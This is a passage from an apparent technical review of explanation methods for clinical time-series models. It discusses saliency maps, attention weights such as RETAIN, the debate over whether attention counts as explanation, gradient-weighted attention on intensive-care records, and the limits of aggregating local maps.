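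Comparing two saliency methods is of limited help in judging whether either is right. If GradientSHAP and smoothed integrated gradients highlight the same heartbeat, that adds little confidence, because they perform almost the same calculation. Occlusion and integrated gradients may both be right even when they disagree, as with the second alarm. A disagreement can also point to redundant inputs, which are a likely cause when single-cell occlusion highlights nothing and Shapley values highlight a great deal.

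To find out why a model gave a patient a high risk, we need maps and tests of that model. For a claim about heart disease in general, the pattern should also survive retraining from different starting weights. Most of the methods tested in Utrecht did only moderately well on this.

Some ECG researchers now publish checks along with their maps. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports that removing the top-scored 20% of the signal reduced the model's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random selection, and that the maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the model's weights. This is good evidence that the maps were not arbitrary. The study also found that 61.4% of the total relevance fell on the QRS complex, and took this as agreement with clinical expectations. This is weaker evidence than it looks,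 because integrated gradients multiplies each score by the signal's distance from the baseline, so with a baseline of zero the tallest wave tends to get high scores whatever the model has learned. These percentages are also averages over many ECGs, so a method can pass such checks and still produce a misleading map for an individual patient.

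## Attention weights as explanations

Saliency methods need extra computation, and many need a baseline input. Attention weights need neither, because the network computes them on the way to its prediction. An attention layer gives each time step a score e_i, which can be any number, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_j exp(e_j)

The layer then multiplies each time step's vector by its weight and adds up the results. If three hours of a record have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

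Because attention weights are never negative, they cannot show whether an hour raised or lowered the risk. They always sum to one, even when nothing in the record matters much, and a large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the weighted sum. A weight of 0.67 on the first hour therefore does not mean that the hour accounted for 67% of the prediction. The review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes the difference between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation as an active research question.

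### RETAIN

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a network for hospital records whose attention weights would be easy to interpret. Its input is a patient's sequence of visits, each with a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The network works in five steps:

1. **Embedding.** Each code k has a learned vector w_k. The vector v_j for visit j is the sum of the vectors of its codes, so it contains nothing from other visits.
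2. **Visit weights.** A recurrent network processes the visits from the latest to the earliest and gives each one a score. Softmax turns the scores into one weight α_j per visit.
3. **Variable weights.** A second recurrent network, also running backwards, produces a vector β_j for each visit, with one entry between −1 and 1 for each entry of v_j.
4. **Weighted sum.** The network computes c = Σ_j α_j (β_j ⊙ v_j), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
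5. **Prediction.** A final layer computes the score W·c + b and converts it into a probability.

Choi and colleagues compare the reversed order to the way a doctor works back from the present through a patient's history. Reversing the order also lets the recurrent network score an old visit using everything that followed, whereas a network running forwards would give the first visit the same score whatever happened afterwards.

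The variable weights apply to entries of the visit vector, which have no medical meaning, so they are not readable on their own. But steps 1, 4 and 5 only multiply and add, which makes it possible to split the final score into a contribution from each code:

contribution of code k at visit j = α_j × W(β_j ⊙ w_k) × x(j,k)

Here x(j,k) is 1 if the visit includes the code and 0 otherwise. Suppose a patient had a skin disorder at an old visit, and a heart-valve disease and an anticoagulant drug at a recent one. The visit weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the middle factor is 0.1 for the skin disorder, 1.5 for the valve disease and −0.5 for the drug. The contributions are 0.02, 1.20 and −0.40. They add up to 0.82, and with a constant b of −2 the score is −1.18, or a 24% risk. The valve disease raises the predicted risk and the drug lowers it, which can't be seen from their shared visit weight of 0.8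 alone.

The contributions add up exactly, but only if we hold α and β fixed. Both come from networks that process all the visits, so deleting the drug from the record also changes the weights. If the visit weights became 0.4 and 0.6 and the other factors stayed the same, the score without the drug would be 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.5 − 2 = −1.06. The drug would then have lowered the score by only 0.12, although its contribution is −0.40.

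Choi and colleagues found that RETAIN predicted heart failure about as accurately as an ordinary recurrent network. They used 18 months of records from 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. Both models reached an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.790 for logistic regression on counts of the codes in those records.

The evidence for its interpretability is much more limited, because it comes from a single patient. The model estimated this patient's risk at 25%, with small contributions from codes for old skin problems and large ones from codes for recent heart problems. When the researchers reversed the order of the visits, the estimated risk fell to 9%, so the model uses their order. Adding two heart drugs to the record lowered the estimate from 25% to 22%. Choi and colleagues take this to suggest that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk, but the model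 can only show that such codes were associated with lower risk in its training data. The case makes the explanation look plausible, but it does not test whether the contributions are faithful across many patients.

### Weights on hidden states

In RETAIN, each attention weight applies to a vector that describes one visit. In most of the attention models that researchers first examined, a recurrent network processes the series first, and the attention layer weights its hidden states, which already combine information from several time steps.

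Take a series with two measurements, x1 and x2. The first hidden state is h1 = x1, and the second retains most of the first measurement: h2 = 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2. If the attention weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the output is

0.1·h1 + 0.9·h2 = 0.1·x1 + 0.9·(0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2) = 0.91·x1 + 0.09·x2

An attention map would highlight step 2 nine times as strongly as step 1. Yet if the two measurements are equal, the one at step 1 supplies 91% of the output. On an intensive-care record, such a map could lead a doctor to focus on the last hour even though the decisive event happened on the first day.

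The same example shows that attention weights can be nearly irrelevant to a prediction. If x1 = x2 = 1, both hidden states equal 1, so swapping the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the output at 1, even though the map now highlights the other step.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, took an explanation to be a faithful account of which inputs are responsible for a prediction. They argued that if attention weights explain predictions in this sense, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both conditions on bidirectional LSTMs with a single attention layer. Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, which are texts of about 2,000 words rather than measurements. One task was to recognise diabetes and the other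 was to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia.

To test the first premise, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ was between 0.38 and 0.47 for diabetes and about 0.42 for anaemia. A τ of 0.42 means that the rankings agree on about 71% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, τ rose to 0.68 and 0.81. We would expect this rise if much of the disagreement occurs because the LSTM's hidden states mix information from different words.

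Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not the truth about a model either. Two correct saliency maps can disagree, so low agreement between attention weights and gradients would prove little by itself. But they also removed words one at a time, and on most tasks the results agreed better with the gradients than the attention weights agreed with either measure.

To test the second premise, they shuffled the weights at random and also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the model was just as confident that the review was negative. Such alternatives were easy to find on most tasks. The main exception was the diabetes task, where changing the weights often changed the prediction for patients with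 the disease, probably because a few words in their summaries are near-certain signs of the diagnosis.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on five clinical tasks, including predicting death within a year and complications after knee surgery. For predicting death, adding attention to an LSTM raised its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83, although logistic regression on word counts reached 0.82. Attention weights again agreed only weakly with gradients, with τ between 0.24 and 0.49.

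Jain and colleagues then replaced the learned weights in the trained model with weights derived from logistic regression, which gives each word the same score in every context. The AUROC for death fell only to 0.80, and for knee surgery it rose from 0.79 to 0.81. The LSTM evidently benefited from weights that favour informative words but did not depend on the particular weights a doctor would have seen on the map.

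#### A lower standard

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states, not the original words, by their importance to the final decision, so the mixing of inputs cannot count against attention. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

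Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of importance until the class changed, reasoning that a good ranking should need few removals. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information across words before the attention layer, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half of the documents. The gradients measured how much a small increase in each attention weight would change the decision.

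The attention ranking did much better in models that did not mix the words first, where it was about as good as the gradient ranking. Multiplying each weight by its gradient often worked better still. The weights show only how much of each vector enters the sum, and the gradient adds information about what the rest of the network does with it.

#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on weak correlations but rejected the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from alternative weights. They argued that a network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so it might never produce the weights that someone inserts by hand. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only valid one.

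They also pointed out that the test makes sense only on tasks where attention improves performance, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In news classification, making all the weights equal lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The drop was larger in the clinical tasks, from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia.

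To address their own first objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while producing different attention weights. This worked on both clinical tasks. The diabetes network matched the original F1 of 0.775, and its predicted probabilities differed by 0.015 on average. Its weights were far from the original ones (a divergence of 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69), though less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for single documents. A network can therefore produce very different weights by itself and still make nearly the same predictions, which supports the original criticism.

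Their last test supports attention. They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and measured how well it then predicted the diagnosis:

| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| LSTM trained to produce different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 |

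The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter for the diagnosis. The comparison with the alternative weights is less convincing. For diabetes, the alternative weights came from a version of the imitating network whose F1 had already fallen to 0.690, and for anaemia they worked just as well as the original ones. The test also measures whether the highlighted words help to predict the diagnosis, which a word can do even if the LSTM did not rely on it.

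Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. An explanation that only has to be plausible can be one of several, and the right way to test it is to ask people. They agree that the alternative weights should concern researchers who need a faithful explanation.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a faithful explanation must be unique. It need not be when two abnormal readings are each enough to trigger an alarm, since a map that highlights either one is correct but incomplete. But different weights can also give the same prediction because a recurrent network has copied the same evidence into many hidden states, and then neither map necessarily shows where the evidence came from. Researchers can distinguish these cases by replacing the inputs themselves, which also removes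 the copies, but not by swapping the weights alone.

#### The case for saliency instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why researchers were trying to defend attention as an explanation at all. They argue that most papers on the subject aim to find the inputs that mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed for that goal and typically follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle. Attention is also barely more convenient, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

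This is a strong argument about what the methods are designed to measure, but it does not show that saliency methods measure it well. Bastings and Filippova note that some saliency methods are unreliable, and Ismail and colleagues could not clearly distinguish saliency methods from a random ranking when they applied them to LSTMs. A developer who switches from attention weights to gradients may therefore be using a method that targets the right quantity but measures it poorly.

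Their conclusion also applies only to the goal and user they name. They cite a study in which attention weights trained to match human choices helped people finish a task faster, and they think it is worth studying what attention does inside a model. Results from text classification don't carry over to every use of attention, since translation models get much worse when all attention weights are equal.

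### Gradient-weighted attention

The early dispute concerned networks with one or two attention layers. A transformer usually has more layers, each with several heads that compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. With six layers of eight heads, it produces 48 grids of weights for one prediction. Displaying only the last layer ignores how the earlier layers mixed information between positions in the input.

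Attention rollout combines a model's layers by averaging the heads in each layer and multiplying the resulting grids of weights. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that this gives the same map for every class. On a hospital record, the map for "will die" would be identical to the map for "will survive". Rollout also cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

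Their solution multiplies relevance scores for the attention weights by gradients. It obtains the relevance scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides the prediction among the units of each earlier layer in turn. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, simplified the method by using the attention weights themselves in place of the relevance scores. For an ordinary transformer, the simpler version works as follows:

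1. Compute the gradient of the output for the chosen class with respect to every attention weight.
2. In each layer, multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads. Call the resulting grid Ā.
3. Start with a grid R that has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, meaning that each token represents only itself. For each layer from first to last, replace R with R + Ā·R.
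4. Read off the row of R that belongs to the classification token, an extra token from which the model computes its prediction. This row holds one score per input token.

Step 3 includes the first R because a transformer adds each attention layer's output to the token's existing vector, so information can also pass through a layer unchanged. The product Ā·R accounts for the mixing in earlier layers. If a token in layer 2 attends to a token that incorporated a blood pressure reading in layer 1, the reading receives part of the credit.

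Suppose one layer with two heads processes a blood pressure reading and a temperature reading. The classification token has the following attention weights and gradients:

| | Blood pressure | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: weight × gradient | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Head 2: weight × gradient | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.27, set to 0 |
| Average weight | 0.45 | 0.55 |
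| Gradient-weighted average | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The raw weights are slightly higher for temperature. But more attention to temperature in head 2 would lower the predicted risk, so the gradient-weighted map attributes the high risk almost entirely to blood pressure. Like Grad-CAM, the method leaves out readings that lower the risk, and like the plain gradient, it produces a blank map where the output is flat.

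### Results on intensive-care records

Fan and colleagues tested gradient-weighted attention on MIMIC-IV in 2026, using models that predicted death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each task they trained three models: StageNet (a recurrent network), a transformer, and StageAttn (StageNet with an added attention layer). Only the transformer and StageAttn have the attention layers that the method requires, so it could be applied to six of the nine pairings of model and task.

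They compared six explanation methods and a random baseline on about 1,000 samples, using their combined score for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The methods were gradient-weighted attention, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model) and GIM (a gradient method designed for the attention layers of language models).

| Method | Beat random scores | Beat integrated gradients |
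|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

DeepLIFT did worse than random scores in three cases, all on models with attention. Fan and colleagues suspect that DeepLIFT conflicts with the way attention layers compensate for changes. Because attention weights must sum to one, lowering one weight raises the others, which can hide how much the first one mattered. GIM is designed to correct for this effect, but it ranked first only on a model without attention.

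Gradient-weighted attention beat integrated gradients in four of six comparisons, which is weak evidence that it is more faithful. If the two methods were equally good, it would still win at least four about a third of the time. The difference in running time is much clearer, with gradient-weighted attention about 15 times as fast as integrated gradients. Explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality dataset would take an estimated 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 with LIME. Fan and colleagues report that integrated gradients are 36% faster than LIME, which implies that they would take somewhat over 40 hours and gradient-weighted attention roughly three. That is a practical advantage for a hospital that wants to examine a model across its whole population, even if the maps are only equally good.

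These results do not show that raw attention weights are good explanations. Fan and colleagues did not test raw weights, although Yeo and colleagues included them as a baseline. Every score in the winning method includes a gradient, which is consistent with Serrano and Smith's finding that a weight multiplied by its gradient is often a better guide than the weight alone. The benchmark also omitted the plain gradient, so we cannot tell how much the attention weights added.

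Fan and colleagues suggest adding attention layers to recurrent models to make them easier to explain, because StageAttn performed about as well as StageNet. That holds for predicting length of stay, where the extra layer lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and roughly holds for predicting death. But for ketoacidosis, which is rare, F1 fell from 0.17 to 0.06. A hospital would need to check the loss of performance on its own task before changing a model to make it easier to explain.

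### A masking test of raw weights

Raw attention weights may be good enough as explanations in some designs. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) built a network that forecasts a patient's next measurements from a short summary of each variable: its latest value, its recent slope, and the time since staff last measured it. The attention layers weigh the variables directly, with no recurrent network underneath, so each weight corresponds to one variable.

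They tested the weights on intensive-care records with 37 variables, using Serrano and Smith's procedure of setting weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Removing the three highest-weighted variables raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, about 18 times the model's usual error of about 0.0023 on these data. Removing the three lowest-weighted variables changed the error by about 0.00001. The size of the effect depended on which measurement the model was forecasting. The error rose more than a hundredfold for oxygen saturation but only 19% for troponin I, a marker of heart damage.

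Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful, and the result for the top three variables is evidence for this. In many of the text models, by contrast, removing the top-weighted item had little effect. The result for the bottom three is weaker evidence, because removing a term with a weight close to zero can hardly change a weighted sum. They also did not compare attention with a random or gradient ranking, so another method might have found more important variables. They measured forecast error, not the change in the model's output.

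Even if these weights are faithful, they are easy to misread. They depend on which variables staff have measured and how long ago, but not on the measured values. In one case study, a critically ill patient's lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply, had reached 16.96 mmol/L. The model forecast 21.33, and the true next value was 22.42. Bicarbonate had the highest weight, at 0.22, which Joshi and Hauskrecht explain by the link between lactate and the acid balance of the blood. But a patient with normal lactate and the same measurement times would have the same weights, so the weights cannot reflect this patient's condition. The model also uses attention only to compute a correction, which it adds to the latest lactate value, so the weights explain only the forecast rise of 4.37, not the 16.96 it started from.

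## Why saliency and attention became the default

Researchers usually explain clinical time-series models with saliency maps or attention weights, although both have a mixed record in tests of faithfulness. A few of their reasons for choosing these methods concern whether a map accurately reflects the model, but most concern only how easy the map is to produce, publish or look at.

### How widely researchers use them

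Grad-CAM is the most common explanation method for ECG models. *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia* (2026) covers 121 studies of deep learning on ECGs, of which 59 applied at least one explanation technique. Grad-CAM appeared in 18 studies, and attention was the most common technique built into the network. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence and cardiac electrophysiological models*, by Vanegas Müller, Srikijkasemwat and colleagues (2026), covers only studies that explain their models, and found 30 on life-threatening rhythm disorders. Nine used Grad-CAM and six used SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. In both reviews, about three in ten of the studies that explain their models use Grad-CAM. That is a clear lead when there are so many techniques (the first review counted 23), but the second review's abstract overstates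 it by saying that Grad-CAM "dominated".

The broader claim, that most explanations on ECGs are maps, is better supported, because Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME all score parts of a single input. But *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia* names t-SNE as the other leading post-hoc technique, and t-SNE makes a scatter plot of the network's internal vectors for many recordings, so it describes a population rather than one prediction. Maps are also the default only among researchers who explain their models, since 62 of the 121 studies used no explanation technique.

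*Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* mentions a systematic review of 45 studies that found explainable AI for ECGs fragmented and insufficiently validated. The passage ends with four references grouped together, but the source is probably a 2025 review by Manimaran and colleagues on explainable deep learning for classifying heart disease, which appears to be the only systematic review among them. The passage doesn't break the 45 studies down by method, so it doesn't show whether saliency and attention dominate.

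The evidence is different for hospital records. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (2024) lists studies that checked their explanations against the medical literature, of which 25 used SHAP on hospital records and only eight used it on ECGs. Many of the 25 may not have produced a map over time. Di Martino and Delmastro describe SHAP as very suitable for tabular data, where each patient is one row of values, and on such data SHAP ranks variables without showing when they mattered. The evidence for attention weights on hospital records consists mostly of examples such as RETAIN. Fan and colleagues count attention-based models among the dominant families, but a model can use attention without anyone presenting the weights as an explanation.

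### Easy to produce

Post-hoc methods work on a finished model, which matters more as models grow. ECG-FM has 91 million parameters, and its developers pretrained it on 1.5 million ECGs. Few hospitals could repeat that training to get a more interpretable version. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026) applied LIME and Grad-CAM to two of its own models, one convolutional network and one transformer, and then to ECG-FM and ECGFounder. LIME does not need access to the network's internals. Attention weights take even less computation to obtain, if the network has attention layers.

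Because post-hoc maps need no retraining, they describe the model that the hospital will actually run. A network redesigned to be readable may be less accurate or may have learned something different. But a post-hoc map can still misrepresent the model. For example, a plain gradient map is blank when the alarm's output is at its maximum.

Maps also need no labels beyond those used to train the model, unlike many other explanations. To test whether a model relies on "infection", a researcher needs examples of records with and without an infection, ideally marked at the right hours. *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification* (Ayano, Schwenker and colleagues, 2022) lists the main ECG datasets. The large ones mostly have labels for whole recordings. CODE, for instance, has 2.3 million recordings but only seven classes. Datasets with labels for individual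 beats and rhythms, such as the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, are small.

The shortage is only partial. Some of PTB-XL's 71 statements describe the shape of the waveform rather than a disease, so they could serve as concepts. In hospital records, a simple rule can mark the hours when creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is rising.

The lack of labels is a reason to use maps, but it also makes them harder to check, which is if anything a reason to trust them less. If nobody has marked where a pattern occurs, nobody can measure whether the highlighted stretches contain it. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* reports that 43% of the studies it covered did not assess their explanations at all, and only 11% asked clinicians to judge them.

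### From photographs to heart traces

A ten-second ECG with 60,000 measurements gets up to 60,000 relevance scores, too many to read as a list. The scores form a grid of the same shape as the input, so software can display them as colours over the trace. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Disease Diagnosis* (2025) includes an example and argues that such pictures show where the model focuses and help clinicians validate its predictions.

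The overlay helps catch gross errors. If it highlights a burst of electrical noise, something is wrong with either the model or the map. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, count detecting such artefacts among the legitimate uses of explanation methods. But a poor map can look good on an ECG. A map that highlights every QRS complex looks sensible because the tall waves already draw the eye, even if its scores mostly follow the height of the signal, as can happen when integrated gradients use a baseline of zero.

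The format is less appealing for hospital records because a grid of 48 hours by 31 variables becomes a coloured table of 1,488 cells, with no familiar curve underneath.

Coloured overlays were already standard in image recognition, and Di Martino and Delmastro note that researchers have generally adapted explanation methods for time series from work on images and text. Adapting them to ECGs took little effort, since 20 of the 30 studies that Vanegas Müller and colleagues reviewed used convolutional networks, the type Grad-CAM was designed for. Some researchers instead convert the ECG into a picture so they can reuse an image network, as in *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in Holter ECG Recordings by ECHOView Images* (2025). *MM-GradCAM* (2026) adapts Grad-CAM to a combination of one-dimensional and two-dimensional ECG data.

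*Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* applied Grad-CAM to a transformer, which lacks the final convolutional layer that Grad-CAM normally uses. It took the token vectors from the last attention block, arranged them in time order, and ran Grad-CAM on the result. The calculation works, but the map is harder to interpret because, as with attention weights on hidden states, a highlighted token may show where the network collected the evidence rather than where the evidence was.

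Di Martino and Delmastro warn that methods borrowed from images may not account for patterns that recur over time or for correlations between channels. Success on photographs is also weak evidence that these methods work on ECGs. Anyone can check whether a map for "dog" covers the dog, but a map for one-year mortality can't be checked this way because nobody can point to the part of an ECG that indicates death within a year.

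Popularity has not been a reliable sign of faithfulness either. In the tests by Arends and colleagues, the most widely used method for ECGs was among the worst at finding what the models relied on, at least on single averaged heartbeats. *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in Holter ECG Recordings by ECHOView Images* mentions a study in which Grad-CAM highlighted irrelevant parts of the ECG after transfer learning (reusing a network trained on other data). It adds that other studies combining transfer learning with explanation methods did not find this problem.

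### How cardiologists work

Most of the features that clinicians already examine on an ECG, such as the width of the QRS complex, have a location on the trace, and saliency and attention maps also give locations. In one case that Shaulian and colleagues describe, saliency maps for a model that detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, mainly highlighted the ST segment and the T wave.

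When a map agrees with the textbook like this, the agreement is weaker evidence that the map is right than it seems if a bad map would often agree too. Suppose that faithful maps highlight the expected region 80% of the time, and that maps which mostly follow the shape of the signal do so 60% of the time. If we start by giving a map even odds of being either kind, seeing the expected region highlighted raises the probability that it is faithful only from 50% to 57%. The evidence would be much stronger if the test were one that a bad map would rarely pass, such as picking out the two leads with a raised ST segment from all twelve.

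Some ECG signs are also hard to mark on a map. In atrial fibrillation, a map can at best highlight the flat stretch where a P wave should have been, and the irregular spacing between beats is visible only across many of them.

For many newer models, there is no textbook region to compare a saliency map with. Shaulian and colleagues describe a network that detects a weakly pumping heart with an AUROC of 0.93, although doctors do not traditionally diagnose this condition from an ECG. Another network predicted death within a year with an AUROC of 0.85, even on ECGs that physicians had read as normal. Cardiologists who reviewed a selection of these ECGs could not reliably find the patterns the network was using. Shaulian and colleagues consider interpretability particularly important for predictions of this kind, but cardiologists have the least basis for judging a map in these cases. *Advances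 in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* observes that where doctors do know the signs, the explanations frequently highlight features they would have recognised anyway.

Doctors also make decisions about one patient at a time, so an explanation of a single prediction suits their work. In EAGLE, a randomised trial of the model for weakly pumping hearts, primary-care clinicians received each patient's result through the health record and decided whether to order a heart ultrasound. A clinician making that decision wants to know why the model flagged this patient, and a description of its behaviour across a million ECGs would not be enough.

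I find this the most convincing of the practical reasons for local explanations, but it does not favour maps in particular.

A doctor could also look at similar past patients, or at a counterfactual, a slightly altered version of the patient's ECG that would change the prediction. Arends and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals or inherently interpretable models may give clinicians more meaningful insight than saliency maps. Shaulian and colleagues recommend that a report to the physician give the predicted condition, the level of risk, the relevant limitations and an appropriate next step, but they do not list a map.

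### Benchmarks that can only score maps

The last reason is that developers test new explanation methods in a way that works only if the method scores each cell. They need data with known answers, which real patient data rarely provide, so they generate artificial series in which they know which cells determine the label, as Ismail and colleagues did. They then check whether the method gives those cells the highest scores.

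Suppose that a researcher generates records of 48 hours and 31 variables, and that the label depends on whether creatinine rises while urine output falls. In one record this happens over six hours, so the answer key marks 12 of the 1,488 cells. Two explanations compete:

- A saliency map highlights 20 cells, including nine of the 12. Its precision is 9/20 = 0.45 and its recall is 9/12 = 0.75.
- A global explanation states the rule itself: "the predicted risk goes up when creatinine rises while urine output falls". It names no cells, so it gets no score.

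The researcher could turn the rule into a map by highlighting both variables for all 48 hours. This highlights 96 cells, so recall is 1 but precision is 12/96, or about 0.13. The rule's F1 score is then 0.22, compared with 0.56 for the other map, even though the rule completely describes how the label arises. Highlighting only the hours in which the pattern occurs would fix the score, but the researcher would then have built another method for making maps. The benchmark also doesn't measure what the rule adds, which is the direction of each change and the requirement that the two happen together.

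Recent papers show the same constraint in different forms. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) criticizes integrated gradients for marking too large an area, which assumes that a good explanation is a small set of cells in the right place.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Fan and colleagues used on real hospital records, can be measured without knowing in advance which inputs matter. But the researcher still needs a ranking of the inputs to decide which to remove and which to keep, and all six methods in that comparison score inputs.

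The clearest case is the 2026 study by Yeo and colleagues, because their method starts from the model's internal activity rather than its input. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features could support a global account of the model, but Yeo and colleagues test the method in the same way as a map, with raw attention weights among the baselines. Even a method built on internal features has to produce scores for cells to be compared with older methods.

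These tests probably also influence how researchers design their methods. For example, Dynamask's nearly all-or-nothing masks suit a benchmark that labels every cell either relevant or irrelevant. The benchmark may not be why Dynamask uses such masks, since they are also easier to read, but a method that expressed its findings as gradual trends or interactions would be at a disadvantage on such a benchmark.

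Comparing a new method with older ones is good practice, and artificial data, unlike a cardiologist's approval, can show that a map is wrong. A high score is therefore some reason to believe a method's maps, at least on similar data and models. But this evidence is limited, because an accurate model may not use every cell in the answer key, and some of the older maps are no better than a random ranking.

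Benchmarks influence which methods developers build more than which ones cardiology researchers use. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* found that only 11% of studies evaluated their explanations with proxies or statistical analysis, while 37% compared them with results in the literature. Most applied researchers therefore choose from methods that developers selected using tests the researchers do not run themselves.

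## Why local maps do not add up to an account of the whole model

On time series, an average of patients' saliency maps can be useless as a description of the whole model, even when every map is faithful. Averaging is an obvious approach because a hospital that can draw a map for one patient can draw one for all of them. The argument against it has five premises, some much stronger than others.

### Positions are not shared across patients

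Suppose ten patients each have a ten-second ECG with one abnormal beat, which falls in a different second for each patient. A model detects all ten beats, and each map gives a score of 1 to the second with the abnormal beat and 0 to the rest. The average map is 0.1 in every second, the same as if each map had spread its relevance evenly over the recording. The average therefore doesn't show that every map highlighted an abnormal beat.

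Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026) write in *L2GTX* that methods for explaining time series seldom extend to a whole class of inputs, partly because events vary in position and length.

This problem is less serious in datasets where positions have a shared meaning. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) measured how similar the maps are within each class. They compared every pair of maps using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis to find the best match before measuring the distance. Two maps can therefore count as similar when the same features occur in the same order but at different times. The maps were much more similar on GunPointAgeSpan, a set of centred recordings of hand movements, than on the sensor recordings in FordA, whose features are less localised. Similarity also depended on the saliency method. Guided Grad-CAM gave very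 stable maps on all datasets, which Löffler and colleagues attribute to its low resolution, so maps can also agree because they are blurred.

Medical data fall at both ends of this range. The waves of a normal heartbeat come in a fixed order, so researchers can align heartbeats before averaging the maps. In intensive care, hour 1 is the hour of admission for every patient, but an infection may begin in hour 5 or hour 40.

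A second objection is that patients share variables, so scores can be combined by variable even when positions do not match across patients. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) adds up each variable's scores over all time steps, then averages the totals over many samples. On hospital records, the same calculation would rank the variables, for example with creatinine first and blood pressure second. This ranking is a global explanation, but it does not show when each variable mattered. It is least useful for a single-lead ECG, which has only one variable to rank.

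### A map shows where, not what

Suppose researchers have aligned the heartbeats and every map highlights the T wave. The model could be using the wave's height, slope, width, or distance from the QRS complex, which have different medical meanings. Tall, narrow T waves can be a sign of high potassium, while a T wave that ends late can signal a risk of dangerous rhythms. A model that detects either pattern relies on the T wave, so knowing that it relies on the T wave is not enough to determine which pattern it has learned to detect.

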